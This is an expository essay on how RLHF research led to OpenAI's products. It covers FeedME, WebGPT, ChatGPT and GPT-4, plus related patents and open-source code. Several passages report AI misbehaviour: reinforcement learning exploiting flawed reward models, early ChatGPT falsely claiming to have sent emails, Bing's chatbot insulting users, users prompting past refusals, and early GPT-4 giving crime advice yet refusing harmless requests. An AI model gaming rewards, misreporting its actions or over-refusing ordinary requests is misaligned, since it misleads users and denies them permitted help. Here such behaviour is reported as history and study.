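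The underlying model had changed too. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces text-davinci-001 to the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 to code-davinci-002, a later model that was also trained on billions of lines of code. Any improvement people saw from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003 therefore reflected a new base model as well as RLHF.

### How different is FeedME from RLHF?

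FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", trains a model to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7. It does not use a reward model.

A simplified calculation shows how much weaker the push is. Suppose a single model writes all the outputs, and let q(x, y) be the chance that a rater gives reply y to prompt x the top score. A model that imitates the top-scoring outputs perfectly will produce each reply with a probability proportional to

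(starting probability) × q(x, y)

FeedME multiplies a reply's relative probability by q, the share of raters who give it a 7. If two replies start out equally likely, and 40% of raters give the first a 7 while 10% give the second a 7, the first becomes four times as likely as the second. Ideal RLHF instead multiplies by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

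Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. At that strength, a reward lead of only 0.1 multiplies a reply's odds by exp(5), or about 148, if training reaches the optimum. Yet a lead of 0.1 corresponds to only a 52.5% predicted chance that people prefer the reply. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the comparison explains why reinforcement learning can both improve a model further and exploit a faulty reward model more badly. Repeating FeedME can narrow the gap somewhat, because a second round multiplies the odds again, from 4 to 16 in this example. FeedME still treats a reply that scored 6 the same as one that scored 1, since it discards both.

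OpenAI did not explain why it sold FeedME models while its researchers were writing about RLHF. Cost and reliability are plausible reasons. In the paper, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning. It also damaged skills that some customers needed, and the researchers found only a partial remedy.

The product models nevertheless used the same human feedback data as the research models, according to an OpenAI footnote, and the paper's screenshots of the rating software fit that account. For each prompt, contractors first scored every output from 1 to 7 and then ranked them, so one session could supply both the 7s used for FeedME and the rankings used to train a reward model. This is good evidence that the product came out of the research project, even though it did not use the project's best-known method.

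### Did FeedME models copy RLHF models?

RLHF may also have reached customers indirectly. If an RLHF model wrote some of the outputs that scored 7, a FeedME model trained to imitate them would pick up some of its behavior. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Leike said that the rated outputs came from several earlier fine-tuned models, and that probably few or none came from models with only pretraining. According to cfanz.cn's translation of the index, OpenAI took the best outputs from all its models.

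Neither statement mentions RLHF models, but Ouyang and colleagues write in the paper that most of the outputs in their comparison data came from supervised models and some from models trained with PPO. If the product models used the same data, as the footnote says, then they probably imitated some replies written by RLHF models. The proportion of such replies could be anywhere from negligible to substantial, since RLHF models wrote a minority of the outputs but may have received a disproportionate number of the 7s.

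RLHF therefore probably influenced the FeedME models, even though OpenAI did not train them with it.

### How RLHF got the blame

On 8 November 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a post on strange behaviour in text-davinci-002. The model often put nearly all its probability on one answer when many would have been reasonable, a pattern the author called mode collapse. The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Conjecture's copy, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), now opens with a correction in which the author reports hearing from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The author left the rest of the text unchanged and asked readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method".

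In the separate post announcing the correction, the author tried to work out how they had become certain of the assumption, but could not remember. They had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months. Some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained it, and when none objected, the author may have taken their silence as confirmation. Other posts and articles made the same assumption. OpenAI's footnote had been public since January, but the author found it only on the day they wrote the correction.

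The error was easy to make because OpenAI used "InstructGPT" for both the models in the paper and the ones on its API. Many people repeated the claim, but they added no evidence because they were all relying on the same misreading or on one another.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from Conjecture, tested the claim once a suitable model was available. It found that the original results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, and that mode collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002. In some cases, RLHF models gave more varied outputs than models with no further training.

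RLHF may still contribute to this behaviour. The correction post cited similar behaviour in two other models trained with RLHF, and a commenter suggested that text-davinci-002 might have learned it from RLHF models' outputs. But the new results are evidence against the simple view that reinforcement learning causes the problem and imitation avoids it. They also show how little a model's behaviour reveals about its training, since careful observers had studied text-davinci-002 and still inferred the wrong method.

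### The index is gone

OpenAI has taken the model index down, so the best evidence about these products is now in copies of it. Besides the Chinese table, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, from March 2023, gives the methods for text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, from November 2023, repeats the entries for 002 and 003 and cites the index as its source. All three match what forum users wrote when the page was new.

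This leaves little doubt about what OpenAI published, but it does not make the content any more likely to be true, because every copy goes back to one page. Scale AI also called text-davinci-003 a true RLHF model, unlike its predecessor, but its wording is close enough to the index's that it may have taken the information from there.

The index's content gives better reasons to believe it. It matched exact model names to particular methods, which a vague or promotional statement would not do. It was also less flattering than the announcement, because it showed that the default models had used the simpler technique. And it is consistent with what OpenAI had written earlier in the footnote about a different training method and in an appendix to the paper. The appendix confirms that OpenAI trained the first instruction model, deployed in early 2021, with supervised learning alone.

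OpenAI may have removed the page because it had little practical use left, rather than because the company doubted the information. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that all four models would be withdrawn on 4 January 2024. With the page gone, nobody can check whether the original was later changed, although the wording for text-davinci-002 stayed the same from the first forum comments to the paper of November 2023. Outsiders can no longer run new tests on the models either. Only OpenAI's training records could show how many of the top-rated outputs came from RLHF models.

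## How was ChatGPT built, and how much did RLHF add?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, two days after releasing text-davinci-003. There is strong evidence that it trained both models with RLHF, but it is much less clear how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed the training data and how people accessed the model, and the people who built ChatGPT gave those changes much of the credit.

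### The training steps

In the post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) called the chatbot a sibling of InstructGPT and listed the steps of its training. The company started from a model that had finished training in early 2022 and belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, the successor to GPT-3.

For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could consult a model's suggestions as they wrote. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

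To collect comparisons, OpenAI used conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI then fitted reward models to the rankings, used PPO to train the chatbot to score well on those models, and repeated the process several times.

OpenAI did not disclose how many trainers it had, how many conversations they wrote or ranked, how large the model was or how strong a KL penalty it used, so nobody could repeat the training from its description. But the description includes the algorithm and the source of the reward, which supports the claim that ChatGPT was trained with RLHF in the strict sense. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the project, confirmed in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that the team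 had used reinforcement learning.

The faults that OpenAI admitted are also consistent with the use of RLHF. ChatGPT was often wordy and repeatedly said that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimisation and trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with four of the makers, Jan Leike explained that nobody had deliberately put the language-model phrase into the training, but raters had ranked it highly. Reinforcement learning against a reward model would be expected to amplify such a habit.

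### A web browser for GPT-3

Schulman told Patel that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked things up before answering. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model received a text summary containing the question and part of a web page, and responded with a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. It then received a new summary, which was its only record of the earlier steps. After collecting some quotations, it wrote an answer that cited them. The citations let human judges check an answer against its sources without researching the subject themselves.

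Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of how to answer questions with the browser and made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty, and for best-of-64 selection, in which the model writes 64 answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Selection doesn't require further training of the model that writes the answers.

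Selection worked better than reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the selected answers to those of the purely imitative model 68% of the time, but preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than selection alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main models. Judges preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. ChatGPT's direct predecessor therefore got its best results from human comparisons and a reward model, without RLHF in the strict sense.

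The Bradley–Terry formula puts these percentages on a common scale. A preference of 58% corresponds to a lead of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points, and 68% to about 0.75 points. Reinforcement learning therefore produced less than half the gain of selection. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitative model's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, matching the gain from reinforcement learning would take about two and a half doublings, or between five and six times as many demonstrations. This estimate is rough because it combines human preferences with a reward model's scores and extends the trend beyond the data. But it suggests that reinforcement learning saved a useful amount of human labour, and that collecting more demonstrations might have achieved the same gain.

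Several things may explain why selection did better than reinforcement learning. Making 64 attempts uses more computing and lets the model visit many more websites before the reward model chooses an answer. The reward model had also learned mostly from selected answers and answers by models trained by imitation, so it may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement learning than through selection. For a free chatbot, however, writing 64 answers to every message would be very expensive, while reinforcement learning mostly adds to the cost of training, which the developer pays once.

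Nakano and colleagues caution that they originally saw a bigger gap between imitation and reinforcement learning. Much of it disappeared once they properly tuned the imitative model, adjusting the number of passes through the demonstrations and the randomness of its writing. In any comparison of this kind, researchers who put far less effort into tuning the baseline than into reinforcement learning will overestimate what reinforcement learning adds.

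WebGPT states that its reward model and use of PPO follow earlier work on summaries by Stiennon's team, and it thanks Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project.

### Two projects become one

Schulman recalled that the obvious next step after WebGPT was a version that could hold a conversation, because people usually have follow-up questions and some questions are too vague to answer without asking for details. His team built it on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. They kept the browser at first but came to rely on it less, because the model already had so much knowledge. They also noticed that the model was good at helping with code.

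Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman remembered them as mainly for fun. They could play a character but were not built to help a programmer tidy up code. OpenAI's instruction models did useful work, but they had no particular character and did not hold conversations.

The instruction models were OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort, because customers were already paying for them. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned it with its instruction-model methods. According to Schulman, the results were sometimes amazing, but the model also made things up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Most of the company lost interest in chat for a while. Schulman's team kept working on it and eventually combined the two projects' datasets, hoping to get the strengths of both.

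Schulman gave this account well after ChatGPT's success, and he had led the project, so he had reasons to make it look far-sighted. Yet he described it as a side branch that colleagues forgot about. In the launch post, OpenAI also said it had mixed new dialogues with the InstructGPT dataset, which supports his account of combining the data.

In an interview with Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, Schulman mentioned earlier papers on RLHF but named the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games as the first version that resembled OpenAI's current practice. He "decided to jump on the bandwagon" after the safety team's work on summaries, around the time GPT-3 finished training.

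### Why did ChatGPT catch on?

Accounts of ChatGPT's success usually credit a stronger underlying model, training on dialogue, a free and simple web page, reinforcement learning, or some combination of these. All four may have helped, but the release dates and OpenAI's statements limit how much some of them can explain.

The underlying model does not explain why ChatGPT caught on when it did. Customers had been using GPT-3.5 models through the API for months, and Leike told Heaven that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than those earlier systems. Schulman agreed that standard benchmarks showed little difference. A strong model may still have been necessary, but OpenAI never released a ChatGPT built on the original GPT-3, so there is no way to check whether a weaker version would have caught on.

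Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to make a model popular either. OpenAI had used PPO to train text-davinci-003 from a model in the same series as ChatGPT's and released it the same week as ChatGPT, but it remained a tool for software developers. Schulman told Patel that another instruction model trained with reinforcement learning had come out shortly before ChatGPT. This must have been text-davinci-003. He thought that anyone who added a chat interface to it would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT, although it was better at poetry and less accurate about facts and its own limits. If he is right, the two models differed much less in quality than in popularity, mostly because of how people could use them.

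Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's makers, emphasised the data. He told Heaven that the team had added conversations and adjusted the training process a little, and that the conversations had "a big positive impact". This is largely compatible with the explanation from reinforcement learning, because conversations supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings. Fedus was comparing ChatGPT with InstructGPT, so his remark is about the material people judged rather than how OpenAI used their judgements.

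OpenAI's launch post includes one side-by-side comparison of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and offered to imagine the visit. This is a clear improvement, but OpenAI chose the example and did not state which InstructGPT model it used. If it was text-davinci-002, the two models differed in both dialogue data and reinforcement learning. If it was text-davinci-003, reinforcement learning cannot explain the difference, because both models were trained with it.

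Before the launch, the team tested the chatbot on 30 or 40 friends and relatives. Schulman told Manke that they basically liked it but "no one really raved about it". Fedus remembered the test more warmly, as a sign that people might enjoy the product. The testers used the same kind of chatbot that later caused a sensation, but their reactions did not predict it. Schulman suggested three reasons for the public's response: ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, it invented facts slightly less often, and users learned from one another's examples. The last effect needs a large public with free access, so such a small test could not have revealed it.

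The journalist Heaven calls RLHF "ChatGPT's secret sauce", but none of the four makers made a comparable claim in the published interview. Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment team, thought the model had become better aligned with what people wanted, but he listed the chat interface as part of that. When asked what was driving the chatbot's popularity, he said, "We don't know."

### Comparisons with and without reinforcement learning

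OpenAI did not publish a comparison of two versions of ChatGPT that differ only in reinforcement learning. The nearest substitutes each change something else as well:

| Comparison | Underlying model | Human data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, imitation alone and with PPO | Same | Comparisons added | Added |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Same series | Unknown | Added |
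| GPT-4 before and after all further training | Same | Demonstrations and comparisons added | Added |
| text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | Same series | Dialogue added | In both |

WebGPT's 58% preference is the cleanest result, but it comes from a narrow task and an older model. As with InstructGPT's 73% preference over the supervised model, only the model trained with reinforcement learning had used the comparisons, so some of the gain may come from that extra data.

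When text-davinci-003 came out, Scale AI compared the two davinci models by having them label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, the newer model scored more than 30% higher than the older one and about as well as the older one did with examples. The newer model was no better at judging reviews, but it no longer needed examples of what the user wanted.

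The newer model was also better at following requests for rhyme or a particular metre, which the older one often ignored. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer, and when asked for a single sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with the older model's 23. Judges preferred the newer model's explanations for its labels about 75% of the time, even though only the older model had an example to follow. They may have preferred them partly for their length.

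Comparing this pair may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things besides replacing FeedME with PPO. Its list of models, which a Microsoft employee copied into the discussion *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (Machida, 2023), describes text-davinci-003 only as "an improvement on text-davinci-002". According to the model index, even models trained by the same method might have used different data. If text-davinci-003 had newer or better data, the comparison exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning. But text-davinci-002 was probably trained to imitate some replies written by RLHF models, which would make the comparison understate the effect. Scale AI was also not a neutral judge, since it had supplied human feedback to OpenAI and was advertising its own testing software.

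OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained GPT-4 with the finished model on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, including law and university-entrance tests. The pretrained model averaged 73.7%, and the finished model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining. The finished model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a gain from one could have cancelled out a loss from the other. Together, the two stages added almost nothing to the model's average multiple-choice score.

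The further training made a clear difference on other measures. The pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, while the finished model did much better. OpenAI noted that it had not checked whether the data for the later stages contained TruthfulQA questions, so part of that gain might be memorisation. The further training also worsened the model's calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. On a set of exam-style questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was close to calibrated, and the finished model was much less so.

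Changing the underlying model also had a large effect. In an OpenAI test, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. Both models had been trained with RLHF, so its presence cannot explain the difference, although OpenAI had also improved the later stages of training for GPT-4.

### "Pretty close" without reinforcement learning

Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought so, more or less, if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning. In his view, a single round of training on human-written replies would not have been enough. But with real effort, someone "could have gotten pretty close" by having the model write replies, having people edit them, training the model on the edited versions, and repeating this several times.

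Schulman's reason for repeating the rounds was that a model can't reproduce human writing exactly, even when the writing is excellent. It makes mistakes of its own, and the demonstrations don't show those mistakes or how to correct them. When people edit the model's replies, they correct its mistakes directly. Reinforcement learning has the same advantage because it also trains the model on its own replies, and Schulman described the repeated edits as looking "a bit more like RL".

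OpenAI made the related point in its launch post that the ideal answer depends on what information the model has learned, which differs from what the person writing the demonstration knows. In a hypothetical example, a trainer knows when an obscure bridge opened and writes the year in a demonstration. This trains the model to give the year if it has already learned it, but to guess if it has not, and it may then guess about other bridges too. Judging the model's own answers can discourage such guesses, but only if the judges can recognise them. OpenAI acknowledged that during reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth".

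Schulman's estimate is an opinion, and nobody published the experiment that would test it. It still deserves weight, because he helped invent PPO and led the team that used it on ChatGPT, which gave him an incentive to call reinforcement learning indispensable. His alternative removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm but keeps people correcting the model's outputs over several rounds, which is the most expensive part of the process. If he is right, human feedback mattered a great deal to ChatGPT, and RLHF in the strict sense was a convenient way to use it.

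Later improvements to GPT-4 suggest the same thing. Patel noted that the version current at the time of the interview scored about 100 points higher than the original on Elo, a rating system from chess, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to training after pretraining, and listed more and better data, more rounds of release and data collection, and changes in what the company asked people to annotate. He did not mention a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

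### The Bing chatbot

In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot soon became notorious for insulting users or declaring its love for them. Some observers saw this as a natural experiment, because Bing's chatbot ran on a stronger model than ChatGPT but behaved far worse. If Microsoft had skipped RLHF, the difference in behavior would show what RLHF does.

Outsiders do not know how Microsoft trained the model behind Bing. OpenAI told Heaven that it was one of OpenAI's "next-generation models", which Microsoft had customised for search, and that it incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5". Those advancements might have included a reward model, some fine-tuning data, or only general lessons, so we cannot tell from the statement how much RLHF the model received, if any.

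Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning. It read web pages during chats, including articles about itself, and followed Microsoft's instructions about its character. Either difference could have contributed to the strange conversations.

Schulman's story makes Bing's bad behaviour even weaker evidence that it had gone without RLHF. OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the methods from its main reinforcement learning project, and they were still sometimes unhinged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hurried release of GPT-4 would misbehave in public 80% of the time without RLHF and 50% of the time with it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so someone who started at even odds would be only 62% sure that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Even if they were certain, the other differences between the two products would remain unexplained.

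### Average answers, worst answers and ease of use

Reinforcement learning probably made the average answer moderately better, as measured by human preference. WebGPT and InstructGPT both support this. The size of the gain for ChatGPT itself is unknown, and part of that preference may have been for longer answers.

RLHF's effect on the worst answers is harder to measure, because rare failures barely change the results of preference tests. If two chatbots were equally good on 99 prompts out of 100, but only the first gave an appalling answer to the remaining prompt, judges would prefer the second chatbot 50.5% of the time. A company would need tens of thousands of comparisons to be sure the two differed. Yet the appalling answers may determine whether the company can release the product.

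OpenAI claimed in the launch post that RLHF had achieved "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but the post gave no figures. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT had seemed a bit more factual and safe than other models in the team's limited evaluations before the launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, added that the model had learned to refuse many requests through training on human preferences, but that it was quite easy to write prompts that got round the refusals.

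OpenAI was blunter about GPT-4, reporting that after RLHF its models could still give advice on committing crimes and could also refuse harmless requests. An early version refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI traced such faults partly to incomplete instructions for the people who compared replies. To correct these faults, it wrote explicit rules and had GPT-4 classify replies by those rules, for instance as a proper refusal, a rambling refusal or a safe answer. During reinforcement learning, the model received an extra reward, based on these classifications, for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The later version listed places to buy cheap cigarettes and warned about smoking. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but both models had been through RLHF, so the reduction reflects these additions to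 RLHF and the new underlying model.

The best-supported change is that the model became easier to steer towards the wanted behaviour. Users of text-davinci-003 could leave solved examples out of their prompts. Trainers could choose the best of several replies without writing a perfect one or explaining their choice. When those choices were too vague, OpenAI could add a new rule to the reward.

However, Schulman credited much of this ease to the chat format. Contractors found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text in a "nice or helpful way", but they knew intuitively how a helpful robot should talk, so their judgements produced a more consistent character. Some behaviour also took very little data to specify. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do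 such things fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples did not mention.

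## Do citations, patents, code and staff connect the papers to the products?

Citations and staff records connect the papers to ChatGPT. OpenAI's references lead from the chatbot back to the 2017 experiments, and some of the people who worked on each step also worked on the next. OpenAI's patents contain almost no trace of the method, and its public code stops well short of the products.

### Tracing the references backwards

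The post introducing ChatGPT has three numbered references, but it cites none of them when describing how the model was trained. OpenAI cited the 2020 summarisation paper by Stiennon's team and a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton when it partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on "well-known over-optimization issues". The third reference, on bounties for people who find harmful behaviour in algorithms, helped inspire a contest for users who reported ChatGPT's faults.

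The evidence about ChatGPT's method is in the text of its announcement and in ordinary web links. OpenAI wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, and linked to the InstructGPT announcement and to PPO. A program that counted only numbered references would miss InstructGPT. It would connect ChatGPT to Stiennon's paper, which is a real ancestor, but only because OpenAI cited it in a remark about a side effect.

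Three of the 20 references in the InstructGPT announcement are to the "alignment research" that OpenAI said it was applying to its product: the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, the 2020 paper on summaries and the 2021 paper on summarising books. Two more are to FLAN and T0, instruction models that were trained on academic datasets and that OpenAI called "related". Of the other 15, nine concern the harms language models can cause or ways of testing for them, and six concern other ways of controlling what a model writes.

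Those three papers did not contribute equally. When Ouyang and colleagues introduce RLHF as their method, they cite the 2017 and 2020 papers but not the book paper. The book paper came out in September 2021, eight months after OpenAI's first instruction model reached customers, so it cannot have been the source of that model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano describes the book paper as a separate project about tasks where people need an AI system's help with some of the parts. OpenAI's reference to the book paper therefore shows that the two projects belonged to one research programme, but not that one borrowed from the other.

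FLAN and T0 also appeared too late to be the origin of OpenAI's instruction models, since both date from autumn 2021, though OpenAI could have learned something from them later.

"Our alignment research" slightly overstates OpenAI's share. The 2017 paper lists two of its six authors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI, three at DeepMind and one at Google Brain. Later in the announcement, OpenAI wrote more accurately that it had "helped pioneer" RLHF.

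The 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, the first in the series to train a large language model, is not among the 20 references. A reader has to go back one more step to find it, through the 2020 paper. The whole trace looks like this:

| Later work | Earlier work | How the later authors used it | Borrowed method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | InstructGPT | "The same methods", with slightly different data collection | Yes |
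| ChatGPT | Stiennon and colleagues; Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Support for a remark about over-optimisation | No |
| InstructGPT | Christiano and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues | The technique applied to GPT-3 | Yes |
| InstructGPT | The book paper | Part of the same research programme | Not shown |
| InstructGPT | FLAN and T0 | Related work, and rivals in a test | No |
| Summaries, 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues | The approach "follows directly" from it | Yes |
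| GPT-2, 2019 | Christiano and colleagues | The 2017 system, with pretrained networks | Yes |
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | Akrour's and Wilson's teams | Basic approach and way of collecting feedback | Yes |

Most of these links are between one OpenAI paper and another, and researchers habitually cite their own earlier work, so a count of citations would mean little. But the papers in the rows marked "yes" describe what they took from earlier work, and the descriptions match the procedures. Several of these descriptions also date from before there was a product to promote. OpenAI already had a practical aim in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. When it announced the summarisation work that year, it placed the project within its work on safety and added the short-term aim of finding out whether human feedback could improve its models "on useful tasks".

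The references are therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT's training developed from the 2017 experiments. They are weaker evidence of how OpenAI trained the models it sold in January 2022, because the announcement that cites the three papers was for models trained with FeedME.

### Patents on everything but the method

In July 2026 the patent-analysis firm PatentVest reviewed all 69 of OpenAI's patent families, which are groups of filings that protect the same invention. Its *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed 49 of them itself and acquired 16 from the chip company Rain Neuromorphics and four from the database company Rockset. None of the 69 covers RLHF, and OpenAI's own filings begin only in mid-2022.

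Two patent applications come close to covering RLHF. One covers quick reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, which OpenAI can use as cheap training feedback. The other covers ChatGPT's memory and describes using reinforcement learning to teach the model which facts about a user are worth keeping. As PatentVest describes them, both protect features of the product rather than a general way of training a model on people's judgements.

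PatentVest explains the pattern by saying that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. Many of the dates fit. OpenAI filed for its Canvas writing tool three days before Canvas appeared, and several of its video filings date from the day before it announced its video generator, Sora. But PatentVest's own list includes exceptions, such as a patent on training the speech-recognition model Whisper and another on training models to represent the meaning of text and code, since competitors cannot observe either kind of training.

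The firm's other explanation is that OpenAI had already published RLHF, and published work bars later patents, even by the people who published it. American law, however, gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply. That year had run out for the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020 before OpenAI filed its first patent application of any kind. But OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022 and published the paper in March, so when it began filing that summer, it still had some months to claim whatever was new in them, such as mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

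Patent applications normally stay confidential for about 18 months after filing. An application on InstructGPT filed within a year of the paper's publication would have become public by the autumn of 2024, so the delay cannot explain why PatentVest found none in 2026. OpenAI probably chose not to file one, or thought the improvement too small to be worth protecting.

PatentVest credits Anthropic with about 17 patent families, but the company filed only one of them itself, for an agent that operates a computer's interface. The oldest of the others have priority dates (the dates used to decide who was first) between 2016 and 2021, and patent records list IBM as an owner. GreyB, a company that sells patent research, counts 39 patents in 18 families. It reports that Anthropic's filings peaked in 2020 and takes this as a sign of "a strong push in innovation during that time", but Anthropic was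 not founded until 2021. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 patents, mostly in networking, software and computer systems. Anyone who used these totals to study AI research would be counting IBM's older work as Anthropic's.

DeepMind patents this kind of research. IPqwery's list *DeepMind Technologies Limited* has 418 entries, including two applications from June 2025 on training with rewards. In one, the developer trains several copies of a model, averages their parameters, and repeats the process from the average. The other covers training on several objectives at once, at least two of them rewards. A second IPqwery list includes "Tied preference optimization for sequence processing models" under 2024 and "Training neural networks using preference feedback" under 2025.

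These filings are an exception to PatentVest's conclusion that leading laboratories leave the science unpatented, which it based only on OpenAI and Anthropic. They also came too late to help trace how the papers led to ChatGPT. Even if they all cited the 2017 paper, the citations would show its influence only on refinements made after ChatGPT. A patent application also doesn't prove that Google, DeepMind's parent, used the refinement in a product.

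Studies that trace research through patents start from a patent and look for the papers behind it. Because there is no patent on ChatGPT's training, such a study would give the RLHF papers no credit, however much OpenAI had relied on them. The patents OpenAI does own would lead to other work. By PatentVest's count, they cite earlier patents from Microsoft about 96 times, IBM 76 times and Google 70 times, but these citations don't show which papers the inventors used.

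Searching the full text of patents for phrases from scientific papers, as Arts and Melluso did, would solve part of this problem. But it would miss some of OpenAI's filings even where the connection is real, because many of them call a language model a "generative response engine" instead of using the ordinary name. PatentVest thinks the company made up the term.

The lack of RLHF patents is very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT came from the papers, because one would expect it either way.

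### Code that outsiders can read

OpenAI released less code as the research came closer to a product. With the 2019 paper, it published the repository lm-human-preferences, which contains code for training a reward model and fine-tuning GPT-2 against it, along with the contractors' choices. OpenAI had tested this code only on the smallest GPT-2, about a sixth the size of the model in the paper. The repository for the 2020 paper, summarize-from-feedback, contains less. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons and the code for running their finished 1.3-billion-parameter models, but running a model is much simpler than training it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published sample outputs and a short description of the models. For ChatGPT, it released no training code.

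Others built on the 2019 repository. The best-known descendant is TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face for training language models with reinforcement learning and related methods. Its documentation stated that its PPO program largely followed the structure introduced by Ziegler's team. Early versions of TRL also matched OpenAI's program in too many details for coincidence to be a likely explanation. They adjusted the strength of the KL penalty by the same rule and had several of the same default settings, including a starting strength of 0.2 and an adjustment period of 10,000 samples.

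For some open models, the chain is therefore complete. In 2023 Hugging Face used TRL to train StackLLaMA, a demonstration model that answers questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The company fitted a reward model to comparisons derived from users' votes, then ran PPO, and published the scripts. Anyone can use them to trace the model to the library and the library to OpenAI's code. This is about as close to a doubly decisive test as the history of RLHF offers, though StackLLaMA was a teaching example, not a commercial assistant.

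Naming the TRL library in a model's documentation doesn't prove that the developer used reinforcement learning, because TRL also has programs for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

People who tried to repeat OpenAI's results found out how much the papers had left unsaid. Shengyi Costa Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rewrote the 2019 program in newer software and tried to match its learning curves, and described the work in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). One of the differences they had to track down was in Adam, the standard routine for adjusting a network's parameters. Adam divides each adjustment by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow software, which applies the constant at a different point in the calculation from PyTorch, the software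 most researchers use now. In PyTorch's terms, TensorFlow behaves as if the constant were multiplied by

1 / √(1 − 0.999^t)

where t is the number of updates so far and 0.999 is Adam's usual setting for how slowly it forgets old gradients. On the first update the factor is about 32, and by the thousandth it is about 1.3. With the same nominal settings, PyTorch therefore makes larger changes early in training, when the gradients are small enough for the constant to matter, and the model can drift further from its starting point. Nobody would learn this from the equations in the paper.

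About five months later, Huang, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the 2020 summarisation work with openly available models, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

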